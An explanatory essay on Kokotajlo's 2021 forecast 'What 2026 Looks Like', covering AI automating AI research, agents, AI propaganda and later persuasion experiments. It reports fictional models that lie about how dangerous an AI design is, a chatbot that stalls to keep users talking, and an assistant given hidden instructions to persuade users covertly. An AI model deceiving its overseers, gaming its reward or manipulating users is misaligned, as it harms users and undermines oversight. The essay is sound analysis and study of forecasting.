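# AI's role inside AI developers in "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), and how AI 2027 continued the story

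## Who wrote the 2021 story, how, and what AI could do then

*What 2026 Looks Like* is a forecast about artificial intelligence in the form of a short, concrete story, which forecasters call a vignette. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum where people worried about advanced AI discuss it. The story runs year by year from 2022 to 2026 and is mostly about chatbots, AI assistants and propaganda. Nearly four years later, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published a longer scenario, AI 2027, in which AI systems take over the research of the company that built them.

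The 2021 story contains almost nothing on that last subject, which researchers call AI R&D automation. The term means that AI systems do the coding, experiments and research that produce better AI systems. This work happens inside AI developers, also known as labs, the companies that train the most advanced models. Automating it could speed up progress, since each better model would help build the next. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI Builds AI* that it could also weaken people's ability to understand and control the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats whether human oversight can keep pace as an open question.

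### The author and the workshop

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation that studies the worst ways advanced AI could turn out. Kokotajlo had been trying to picture how advanced AI might develop for at least a year before he wrote the story. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (June 2020), he objected that people who reason about artificial general intelligence tend to imagine it arriving in a world much like the present one. He thought they could avoid this either by reasoning so abstractly that their conclusions would hold whatever happened in the meantime, or by brainstorming particular changes and checking their reasoning against the list. He took the second approach in that piece, which began as a project for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A vignette takes this approach further, because its author has to put the changes in order and give them dates.

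Kokotajlo began the 2021 story for a workshop on writing future histories, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. He announced it on the AI Impacts blog on 15 June (Kokotajlo 2021, *Vignettes workshop*). According to the LessWrong notice, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, it took place online on 25 and 26 June with the support of Kokotajlo's employer. Participants were to write a plausible future history, read one another's, criticise the implausible parts, then revise and repeat. One sample objection in the notice was that the US government would surely do something at that point in the story. Participants didn't need literary skill or even realistic views about the future, and people who did not want to write could come just to criticise.

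AI Impacts' October 2021 page, *AI Vignettes Project*, describes the same process of drafting and commenting, repeated until complaints about realism die down. One stated purpose was to find out whether abstract views about AI have any plausible concrete version. The group had in mind both scenarios of human extinction and proposals for how things might go safely.

Kokotajlo wrote the first half of his story during the workshop and the second half afterwards, which he found harder. People at both organisations read drafts. Well-informed readers can catch steps that seem silly to them, but they are much less likely to catch mistakes they all share, and these readers came largely from one small community with similar ideas about AI.

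### One year at a time

The recipe in *What 2026 Looks Like* is simple. Write a history of 2022. Then treat that history as having happened, and write 2023 as what would follow from it. Do the same for 2024, with both earlier years now fixed, and carry on. In the language of probability, each chapter is conditional on the ones before it, so the chance that the whole story comes true is a product:

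P(2022) × P(2023 given 2022) × P(2024 given 2022 and 2023) × …

The chance that a whole story is right falls quickly as chapters are added. Kokotajlo gave no odds for his five chapters, but if each had an even chance of being right given the earlier ones, the full story would have a 1 in 32 chance. He expected the real world to diverge from his story soon, but he knew of no equally detailed trajectory that seemed clearly more plausible to him. He asked anyone who later held the errors against him to produce a vignette of their own from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate.

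That is a fair demand to make of critics who have made only vague predictions, but it does not make the story's details reliable. Kokotajlo said he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and at numerous points he kept something that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better and had to move on. The story's omissions are also hard to interpret. If a subject hardly appears, he may have thought it would not matter by 2026, or he may have been busy with something else in that chapter.

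Kokotajlo's main reason for writing year by year was that most stories are, in his phrase, "written backwards". The writer picks an ending and then chooses events that lead to it, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. A writer who has chosen an ending with superhuman AI needs a cause for it, and AI systems that improve themselves are the obvious candidate, so the AI starts doing research whenever the plot requires it. Under Kokotajlo's rule, each development had to follow from the year before.

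An author who writes forward, picking what seems the most likely next year five times in a row, will leave out most surprises. Each surprise is unlikely on its own, but some are bound to happen.

Kokotajlo had other reasons for writing the story. By writing out a concrete example, an author can find that an outcome is more or less plausible than it had seemed. Serious discussion of the future was mostly abstract and covered topics such as faster economic growth or whether one project or many would lead during takeoff, the period when AI progress speeds up sharply. Kokotajlo thought vignettes were a neglected complement to that discussion. He admired the "tales of doom" by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but they gave no dates or durations. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, who wanted someone to write a trajectory with a figure for world GDP in every year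 up to an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he could not write even one that was consistent and plausible, except for an absurdly fast takeoff. The Center on Long-Term Risk also wanted a collection of vignettes for its strategy discussions.

Kokotajlo posted the chapters for 2022 to 2026 to get comments that would help him write about 2027 and later. He intended to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.," but he never published the 2027 chapter, so the story stops before its planned ending.

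### What AI could do in mid-2021

The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. It wrote fluent text and had a rudimentary ability to turn short English descriptions into simple programs, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for code. OpenAI then created Codex by further training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

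On 29 June 2021, three days after the workshop ended, GitHub (2021) opened a limited preview of Copilot, a tool that used a version of Codex to suggest whole lines or functions while a programmer typed. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) quoted GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, as saying that hundreds of the company's developers already used it every day. So a language model was helping with paid programming work before Kokotajlo published any of the story, though at a software company rather than a lab.

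Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how well Codex could program. They wrote 164 small Python problems by hand, called HumanEval, because a model trained on GitHub would already have seen the answers to most published exercises. Each problem had about eight tests on average, and a solution counted only if it passed them all. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8%, which was the state of the art in July 2021, while GPT-3 solved none.

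The score rose steeply with more attempts. To estimate it for k attempts, the team generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and the fraction is the chance that all k are wrong. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems. That figure assumes that someone can run the tests to pick out a program that works. Chen and colleagues also tested a variant of Codex with extra training. At least one of its 100 attempts was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but when they chose one attempt without running the tests, by taking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%.

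The problems were easy. Codex wrote correct code to add one to every number in a list nine times in ten, but it managed to undo a simple scramble of the letters in a string only about once in two hundred tries, even when shown the scrambling code. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory computer science course to solve more of the problems than Codex. They also built artificial tasks by chaining together simple text operations. Each added operation cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two operations can usually chain ten.

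This last result matters most for whether Codex could have done much inside a lab, since research code consists of long chains of dependent steps. Chen and colleagues wrote in an appendix on misuse that Codex might speed up some machine learning development. It was "somewhat effective" at boilerplate, the routine code that resembles what it had seen in training, but did not appear able to build highly complex systems. They expected it to have a limited effect on the cost of software in general, because engineers also spend time talking to colleagues, writing specifications and upgrading old systems.

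The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 455*, that length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, the year after Codex. By May 2026 it had reached about 12 hours.

### From a coding tool to full handover

Copilot is at the low end of how much AI can be involved in an AI developer's own work. Later writers have described greater involvement, and their definitions together give five stages.

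| Stage | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Suggests the next line or function | Write and check the program, and do all the research |
| Assistant to each researcher | Carries out whole engineering tasks on request | Set the tasks and check the results |
| Automation of all coding | Does every coding job the research needs | Choose the experiments and interpret them |
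| Automation of research | Also proposes, selects and interprets experiments | Set the overall direction |
| Full handover | Does nearly all of the research | No longer direct it in substance |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, describes the second stage fairly exactly. A model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Such an engineer can turn a vague request into working code. Codex was far below that level because it began to fail after a few chained instructions.

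The usual reference for the third stage is the superhuman coder of AI 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to that scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define this level of ability: with 5% of its computing budget, a developer could run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. Even then, they expect people to stay in charge in most cases, with elite scientists managing large teams of agents. They argue that coding is easier to automate than research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, because there is plenty of code to learn from and it is easy to check whether a program works. They also suppose that coding might become about a hundred times faster while research as a whole sped up only about fivefold, since somebody still has to wait for experiments to run and decide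 what to try next. Chen and colleagues had made much the same point about ordinary software engineers.

The fourth stage removes all or part of that limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the corresponding system a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold comes close to treating fully automated AI R&D as the end of the scale. OpenAI equates this with either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a fivefold speed-up over the pace of 2024 that lasts for several months. But a company could own such an agent and still have people decide what it works on. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a sharper test, which is to ask what would happen if the people left. At what she calls parity, losing all the humans would slow research less than losing all the AI systems would, although people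 might still be better at many parts of the job. At supremacy, research would go faster without the humans. Her test measures how much people contribute, but full handover also depends on who gives the orders. A developer might keep its staff formally in charge long after they had stopped understanding what they approved, or it might hand over control before the systems were ready.

A developer that reaches one stage may not reach the next. Experts at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* disagreed about whether progress would continue. Some expected each round of automation to help overcome the next obstacle, while others thought the tasks AI could not do would keep limiting the pace of research, however fast the rest became. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the argument in advance. As of January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the two highest levels of research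 work, coming up with ideas and setting strategy, and they thought signs of progress there might not appear until shortly before full automation.

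## What the story says about AI helping to build AI, 2022 to 2026

AI helps to make AI in *What 2026 looks like*, though Kokotajlo mostly covers this in a sentence or two while discussing another subject. In some passages an AI system does a research or engineering job, but no AI system in the five chapters writes an AI developer's code, runs its experiments or decides what it should study next. In other passages a model only supplies data or feedback for training another model, a practice that already existed in 2021.

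### Websites, user data and neurons

The only explicit example of AI programming is in the 2022 chapter, where people dream of assistants that follow instructions in ordinary English. They imagine web development as one of the skills, with a member of the public giving the assistant some files and asking for a personal website like the ones professors have. Such programs aren't yet of much use in 2022. Kokotajlo adds that a working app would produce a lot of data for training better models. The product would help to build its successor in that sense, but people would still design and run the training.

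A year later, the community worried about AI risk begins "a big project" to build an AI system that can automate interpretability. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, such as what makes a particular artificial neuron respond. Kokotajlo thought automating it seemed "maybe doable and very useful", because poring over visualizations of neurons is boring and takes many hours.

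This project is the closest the story comes to AI R&D automation, since the system would do research on AI. But safety researchers start it, and Kokotajlo doesn't suggest that the results would make later models more capable, though they might, since a machine is easier to improve when people understand it. The job is also tedious, and a person has already decided what to look for and needs help getting through it.

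The reader never learns whether the project succeeds. By 2025 the same community has started another research agenda, questioning AI systems about safety, and interpretability doesn't come up again. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) graded the forecasts for 2022 to 2024, including this one in its original wording, that the community "begins" the project. On that wording, the forecast would be correct even if the project started and then failed.

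### Chip design

The story comes closest to a feedback loop that could speed up AI progress as a whole in its 2024 chapter, where AI helps to design chips and developers use chips to train better AI. China and the United States are fighting over chips with export controls and tariffs, yet hardware progress has hardly slowed. Kokotajlo attributes this partly to AI doing some of the design work, which reduces the human talent and time needed to design a chip and so lowers the barriers to entry. He calls the overall effect "small but growing".

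AI could lower the barriers to chip design without speeding up improvement in the best chips. If it lets a less experienced team design a decent chip, more companies can enter the business, and a country that has lost access to foreign chips can replace them sooner. That is enough to explain why trade restrictions don't have much effect in the story.

Design is also only one step in making a chip. AI that speeds up design can do little about a shortage of fabs, the factories that make chips, because they take years to build. In the story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build many new fabs. It returns in 2026, when demand has outgrown the fabs again and the new ones aren't ready.

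In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) suggested that he had overestimated both how fast fabs could be built and how much AI would affect chip design. Kokotajlo agreed, although he said his forecasts had contained too few numbers for anyone to judge how wrong they were. So by his own account, the story probably overstated the only effect of AI on AI progress that grows in it.

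### Who does the research in 2025

In the story, developers stop making their models much bigger after 2023. In 2024 they spend their money on fine-tuning and on distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Distillation uses one model to teach another, but people decide what to teach and why. People also fix the models' faults. In Kokotajlo's example, a company has rewarded a chatbot for long conversations, and staff notice that it is stalling to keep users talking. They write a more nuanced reward function, the rule that scores the model's behaviour during training.

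By 2025 the fashionable line of research is to let models run for longer inside bureaucracies, which are programs that combine many calls to a language model. AI experts think up increasingly clever designs and then improve them by what Kokotajlo calls "grad-student-descent-ing". The term is a joke about gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, in which a computer makes many small adjustments that reduce the error. In grad student descent, people try one variation after another by hand and keep what works.

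This is the closest Kokotajlo's story comes to describing research inside an AI developer, and people do that research. Yet the work looks fairly suitable for automation, because a researcher can run each design on a set of tasks and score it, much as a programmer tests code. An AI system might at least have taken over the repetitive part of the search for designs.

The chapter's big milestone is an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. It learns partly by playing against other AIs. A system that played only other AIs could pick up habits that fail against people, so the developers also build a website for the game and attract a million human players.

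In the story, AI tries the more creative part of research only in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It mostly fails, because the models of 2025 aren't smart enough to come up with particularly helpful ideas. There is at least one report of a good idea, which Kokotajlo attributes to luck because most of the models' suggestions are "plausible-sounding-garbage".

People could run tests to find a working program among Codex's many failed attempts, but no such test exists for ideas about alignment, so an expert has to read the suggestions and reject the bad ones. This takes longer when the bad ones sound plausible, so a model like this could easily take up more of researchers' time than it saves.

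The story's models are better at imitating how researchers write. They use LessWrong's jargon unnervingly well, and at least one post with more than 100 karma, the site's measure of readers' votes, turns out to be mostly AI-written, though someone had cherry-picked it. When Collier asked about this forecast, Kokotajlo said he didn't think it had come true and couldn't remember a case.

Another passage bears on whether people could trust AI with research. Safety researchers contrive situations in which a model seems able to profit from treachery, and find that some models will lie about how dangerous a proposed AI design is. A developer that relied on AI to review its designs would have good reason to worry about that. But hardly anyone in the story is shocked, because researchers can also contrive situations in which the models behave differently.

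### The assistants of 2026

In the last chapter, AI assistants finally work for "various serious economic tasks" and provide all sorts of lucrative services. Kokotajlo doesn't list the tasks, but he writes that everything people in 2021 dreamed of doing with GPT-3 is now happening. Some of those people hoped it would write programs, so a generous reader could include coding. Including AI developers' own code would take a further assumption, because the chapter contains nothing about how they code or do research. The economic effects it describes are on the wider world: many new products and startups, a stock market frenzy over them, and various kinds of workers who have lost their jobs to automation. World GDP growth has not sped up.

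Some details suggest that software and AI are still hard to make without skilled people. A Christian coalition builds its own email client, social network and payment processor, but it is short of money and technical talent, so its software is full of bugs and its models are out of date. A shortage of programmers would matter much less if AI could do most programming by then. Small businesses use Google's models because building large ones is expensive and takes expertise. Kokotajlo was writing about censorship and propaganda in these passages, however, and may not have thought through what they imply about coding.

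When something a chatbot says causes a public outcry, the company still tinkers with the reward function and the training data. The chatbots have learned a good deal about how they were trained from research papers in their training data. They use this knowledge when users ask what it is like to be a chatbot, but nobody in the story asks them to use it to build a better chatbot.

In this chapter, Kokotajlo writes that censorship, propaganda and polarization seem to be getting worse at an accelerating pace, "perhaps because AI is helping out and AI is rapidly improving". A reader looking for research automation could misread this as a claim about the pace of AI research.

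He was more direct about programming in his 2021 replies to readers, where he praised Codex and said he expected AI to create more programming jobs than it destroyed in the short term. That forecast is compatible with AI writing a lot of code, since cheaper software may lead companies to start more projects and hire more people to run them. But it concerns employment in general and doesn't specify how much of a lab's own code AI would write.

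The table matches each passage with the nearest of the five stages between a coding tool and full handover.

| Passage | What AI does | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Personal websites (2022) | Builds them for the public, as a hope | Assistant, but outside AI developers |
| Interpretability (2023) | Is meant to take over tedious analysis | Assistant to each researcher, as a plan |
| Chip design (2024) | Saves designers some talent and time | Assistant, but in the chip industry |
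| Bureaucracy design (2025) | Nothing; human experts do the work | None |
| Alignment ideas (2025) | Offers suggestions, nearly all bad | A failed attempt at part of research automation |
| Serious economic tasks (2026) | Provides services to customers | Impossible to tell |

The story does not depict any of the later stages, which are automating all coding, automating research and full handover. Even for the assistant stage, it has no example of an AI system at work inside an AI developer.

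### What a training run costs

Kokotajlo did include figures for how fast AI research and hardware advance. In the 2025 chapter, pre-training a giant model, the long first phase in which it learns from a huge body of data, takes a tenth of the computing power it took in 2020. Each unit of that computing power also costs a tenth as much. The two savings multiply:

$1 billion × 1/10 × 1/10 = $10 million

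A tenfold improvement over five years is about 1.6 times per year (the fifth root of ten). At that steady rate, the computing power needed for a given model halves every 18 months, and so does the price of each unit of computing power. Together, these cut the model's cost by a factor of about 2.5 each year, halving it every nine months.

This progress is fast, but none of it requires AI to do research. Kokotajlo attributes the cheaper computing power to ordinary hardware progress and to hardware specialised for training AI. The other saving comes from data curation and active learning. In active learning, the model being trained helps select the examples it will learn from, often ones on which its predictions are still uncertain. A model may therefore do some of the selecting, but it does so as part of a technique that people devised.

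For both trends, Kokotajlo relied on Ajeya Cotra's forecast of falling computing costs and gradual improvement in algorithms. He thought his figures implied that near-term progress would be about 50% faster than she expected and that developers would be willing to spend slightly less. If "50% faster" means that five years of his progress equal seven and a half of hers, each of her trends would give a factor of about 4.6 over five years, compared with ten for each of his. On her trends, the billion-dollar model of 2020 would then cost about $46 million in 2025. Kokotajlo's note doesn't explain the faster rate or suggest that he was allowing for help from AI.

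Such help would be easy to add to the sum. Forecasters now often express it as an AI R&D progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster a developer's algorithms improve with AI than they would without it. Suppose AI had doubled the pace throughout the last of the five years. The developer would have made six years of algorithmic progress in five:

10^(6/5) ≈ 16

The model would need about a sixteenth of the original computing power and cost about $6.3 million, compared with $10 million in the story. Kokotajlo was working in whole powers of ten, so rounding could hide a speed-up of this size. The lack of a separate term for AI's help therefore doesn't prove that he expected none. His wording is better evidence that he didn't expect AI to change the trend. He describes the improvements as "gradually accumulating", and a story about AI would probably have mentioned an AI contribution large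 enough to change the trend.

Kokotajlo's later descriptions of the method agree with this. He told Collier that he had extrapolated from how quickly developers were scaling up their models, using work by Cotra and others. He also told a LessWrong user, Thane (2025), that AI 2027 felt more speculative than the 2021 story, because in 2021 he had been trying to predict "pretty business-as-usual" growth in AI capabilities and its effects on society. AI 2027 also predicts growth of this kind for about two years, but then an intelligence explosion begins.

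In a 2021 reply to a reader, Kokotajlo estimated that propaganda and polarization would slow AI companies' research to about "0.9X" its usual speed, so research that would have taken nine months would take ten. If that slowdown applied to the algorithmic trend for all five years, the tenfold saving in computing power would shrink to about eightfold.

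## Agents and propaganda in the story, and how those forecasts fared

Kokotajlo gave propaganda far more space than anything that happens inside an AI developer. Propaganda takes up more than half of the 2024 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, and the 2026 chapter is mostly about propaganda and how chatbots talk about themselves. His other big subject is agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In the story, both act on people outside the developers that built them. Agents run errands, play games and keep people company, while propaganda systems try to influence readers and voters.

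### From the smart buyer to the assistant

Language models in 2021 only continued a piece of text. To use one for a bigger job, a person had to break the job into steps, write a prompt for each step and carry the answers from one to the next. The story's bureaucracies do this automatically. In Kokotajlo's example, a user tells an assistant to buy a USB stick. One part of the program recognises the request as a purchase and starts a "smart buyer" skill. That skill is itself a small bureaucracy, which searches the web, perhaps compares the prices and reviews of a few products, and places the order. The larger program would also have other skills, such as building websites.

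Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that this was basically the same idea as today's agent frameworks, where one agent may call on another and a third may review the work. He couldn't remember whether anyone was building them in 2021, but they had seemed to him an obvious next step once models could write well.

Most of the apps that startups in the story build with bureaucracies in 2023 don't work yet. Bureaucracies struggle in 2024 because each pass through the model is like a snap judgment. To get something closer to reasoning, some make the model write notes to itself and read them back before it continues, a technique now called chain of thought. But the notes drift off the subject until they turn into gibberish. Developers can easily build a bureaucracy that does something impressive, but for most tasks they can't get it to do an acceptable job every time.

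Even a small error rate makes long tasks hard to finish. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A useful agent must therefore be able to notice and correct its mistakes, and a model that has only learned to imitate text has had little direct practice at that.

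The developers in the story solve this with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, gets a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. In 2025 they put a large pretrained model inside a bureaucracy, replace many of the hand-written prompts with trained neural networks, and train the whole system to play Diplomacy, a board game that requires both language and planning because players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray them. Kokotajlo was combining the game-playing systems of the 2010s with the language models that came after them. Safety researchers in the story can ask a model whether it is about to betray them. The models often lie, but nobody minds because lying is part of the game.

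By 2026 in the story, developers have applied the method to bigger models and more games. Users can download a companion that plays video games with them and talks intelligently about the game, and a slightly smarter version comes out every month. The same method finally produces assistants that work. People ask them to order toothpaste or to check whether a cover letter sounds professional. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly.

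### Agents that practised on code

AI reached the Diplomacy milestone three years early, when Meta built Cicero in 2022. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Kokotajlo commented under *What 2026 looks like* that the milestone had come faster than he expected, though in a way that generalised less. He later told Collier that Cicero had been "kind of cheating", because it was only as good as human players if they didn't know they were playing an AI. As he remembered it, Meta kept Cicero anonymous because its tests suggested that people who knew could trick it into giving up its resources.

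Developers combined reinforcement learning with language models, as Kokotajlo had expected, but in 2025 they trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research problems instead of games. Cicero did not lead to the assistants of 2026, and he called his account of this step "totally wrong". He also thought he should have worked through the business case more carefully. Most video games are expensive for a model to process because they involve so many images, and a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft wouldn't bring OpenAI much more revenue.

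AI assistants arrived about when Kokotajlo had predicted. He told Collier that 2026 was the year of the AI assistant, after years of talk, and that he had underestimated how many people would be using chatbots by then. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

For AI R&D automation, what the agents practised on matters more than when they arrived. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. Diplomacy provides one, because somebody wins, but the developers in Kokotajlo's story also needed their million human players. Coding needs no opponents, because a computer can score a program by running tests on it, as Chen and colleagues did with Codex in 2021. The computer can repeat this as often as the developer can afford.

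Many people at AI developers also spend much of the day coding, so an assistant trained on coding problems had already practised part of its makers' job. One trained on Diplomacy would have practised negotiating and bluffing, and its makers would have had to find out whether those skills carried over to useful work. The step from selling agents to using them inside the company, which the story leaves out, was therefore much shorter than it would have been by Kokotajlo's route.

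His rule of deriving each year from the one before may even have led him to miss that step. His agents of 2025 had learned Diplomacy, so the more natural question for 2026 was what else they could play. If they had learned to program, he would have had to ask what their developers would do with them. Even then, he might have got only as far as automated coding, since writing code that passes tests is different from knowing which experiment to run.

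### Opinion as the reward

The propaganda in *What 2026 looks like* also comes from training systems to raise a score, but the score depends on what people believe. It grows out of A/B testing, in which a publisher shows two headlines to randomly chosen readers and keeps the one that gets more clicks. By 2024 companies in the story are testing different opening paragraphs too, and they fine-tune a language model on the results so that it writes better candidates. Some then change the target from clicks to opinions. They use random polling to estimate how far an item moves the people who see it:

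score of an item = average opinion of people who saw it − average opinion of people who did not

A propagandist can use this score to pick among existing items or to train a model that writes new ones. In the story, the first major use is to reduce vaccine hesitancy in 2022. Political campaigns then use the technique heavily before the 2024 election, which Kamala Harris wins.

Newsfeeds and chatbots get similar goals. A newsfeed's score depends partly on how likely the user is to write something in the next 48 hours that deserves censorship. Older chatbots changed the subject when controversial topics came up, but new ones earn some of their reward by persuading the user to hold "better views". Russia uses language models to produce fake grassroots opinion cheaply, and China pursues the technology more enthusiastically than the West. Kokotajlo first wrote that most Americans got their news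 from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, where AI boosted much of the political material. He added a note when Katja Grace pointed out that this was probably an exaggeration, since many people over forty got their news from television, radio or print.

Opinions are much harder to measure than clicks. Suppose half the public agrees with a statement, and an article raises that to 51% among its readers. A pollster who asks each person once, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 39,000 people in each group:

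n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

A company training a model wouldn't need this much certainty about each article, because it could combine weak signals from thousands of them. But it would still have to find out what many people thought, whereas a website records clicks automatically.

In the story, the internet has split by 2026 into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda. The Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin each control one. Most people stay largely within one territory and adopt its opinions without noticing. Big ideologies have an advantage because small organisations that use a large company's models also take on the models' slant. Various countries have passed laws against AI propaganda, but the laws cover only some kinds and governments often enforce them badly. Western politics is close to paralysis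 because the politicians' own views come from the same environment.

### A route to disaster that needs no AI researchers

Kokotajlo had described most of these fears in a 2020 essay about "persuasion tools". His examples were software that analyses audiences, feeds that select people's news, chatbots, coaches that advise someone during a conversation, drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that hijack other AI systems. Many of these already existed in weak form. He thought they could become much stronger before anyone built artificial general intelligence, because an AI doesn't need every human ability to persuade people. Language models had also made it easy to measure traits such as a person's ideology, and developers can train a system to change whatever they can measure.

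Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them, and the public's ability to reason together to get somewhat worse, but he did not expect AI to drive the world insane. Even a modest decline worried him, because it would make society slower to notice and solve problems with AI. The date that mattered to him was when it became too late to reduce the risk, which could come well before any AI seized power. Persuasion tools could bring that date forward. He thought there was a 5% chance that they were a more important problem than AI alignment.

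The essay's title raised the possibility of an AI takeover without general intelligence or agency. Kokotajlo later told a reader that this wording had been a mistake, but he defended a version of the idea. In this version, members of a movement use a persuasion tool on themselves to become more faithful believers, and on outsiders to win recruits. Humans would do all the planning, fighting and governing, but on behalf of beliefs that the software maintained. Kokotajlo thought everyone was wrong about something, so people who used the tools this way would entrench some of their own errors.

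One reader objected that this wasn't really about AI, because some values always spread more easily than others and any new technology can change which ones do. Kokotajlo agreed, but he thought persuasion tools deserved particular attention because they were already arriving and would favour the ideologies that controlled the technology platforms. Another reader pointed out that people had misused writing and radio at first, and that communication seemed to have become more truthful after more people gained access. Kokotajlo was not optimistic that this would happen again, since nearly the whole world was already on social media.

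The essay helps explain why the 2021 story has so little about what happens inside AI developers. Kokotajlo believed that people could lose much of their influence over the future through the decay of public debate, which doesn't require AI to do any research. He had also predicted that persuasion tools would leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies, because larger movements have more money and data for building such tools. The story's four territories in 2026 are a concrete version of that prediction.

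### Kokotajlo's own verdict

Around the time ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo commented that he had become a bit less concerned about AI propaganda. He wasn't sure why, and suggested that he might just be in a more optimistic mood. In 2026 he told Collier that he had "basically missed this" part of the story. AI propaganda did exist, but there was less of it than he had feared.

His usual explanation was that governments, companies and political parties had been slower to use the technology for bad purposes than he had expected. In the interview he said this might be wrong and offered another reason. In 2021, he thought many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and were influencing public debate through moderation. He assumed they would soon use AI to do the same, and that their opponents would respond by building separate services. But that kind of moderation went out of fashion. Some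 companies became more explicitly neutral, and others moved towards Donald Trump.

The right did gain a large platform when Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, but many left-wing users stayed. Kokotajlo said he would have claimed success if the division between X and its rival Bluesky had gone further. He also accepted that partisan networks such as Truth Social had appeared without help from AI. Much of the forecast was about the politics of technology companies, and in 2021 he had far less evidence about that than about the growth of AI models.

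Kokotajlo still had "huge error bars" on how much influence AI propaganda was having. It might be having as much as he had forecast without anyone realising it, or its influence might be negligible. The people who run bot farms know more, but they don't publish papers. He didn't think chatbot companies were secretly steering their users' politics, partly because no whistleblower had reported it. He expected any company that tried this to avoid obviously slanted answers, so he thought researchers should look more at the effect on users and less at what the chatbot wrote.

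### What persuasion experiments found

AI can change people's minds when they agree to discuss politics with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up to one experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

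The team also built something close to the mechanism in Kokotajlo's story. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, but only 0.6 points on average to models that large developers had already refined. One small open-source model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. This method could therefore help a propagandist who lacks a giant model.

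Tailoring the argument to the individual helped much less, adding under half a point on average. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that looked like them, worked best. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by nearly 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

These participants were paid, and they had a political conversation because the study required one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation much closer to Kokotajlo's nudging chatbots. They built a general-purpose AI assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

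In one group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the assistant without those instructions. At the end, people in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

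| Average shift towards the side the AI argued for | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitudes, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a shift of 0.034 is very small. It was small partly because basic income seldom came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Velez and colleagues had already tried to create more openings by adding economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen.

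Rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in the first group raised the chance of meeting at least one of these arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that figure gives an estimate of the effect on the people whom the arguments reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

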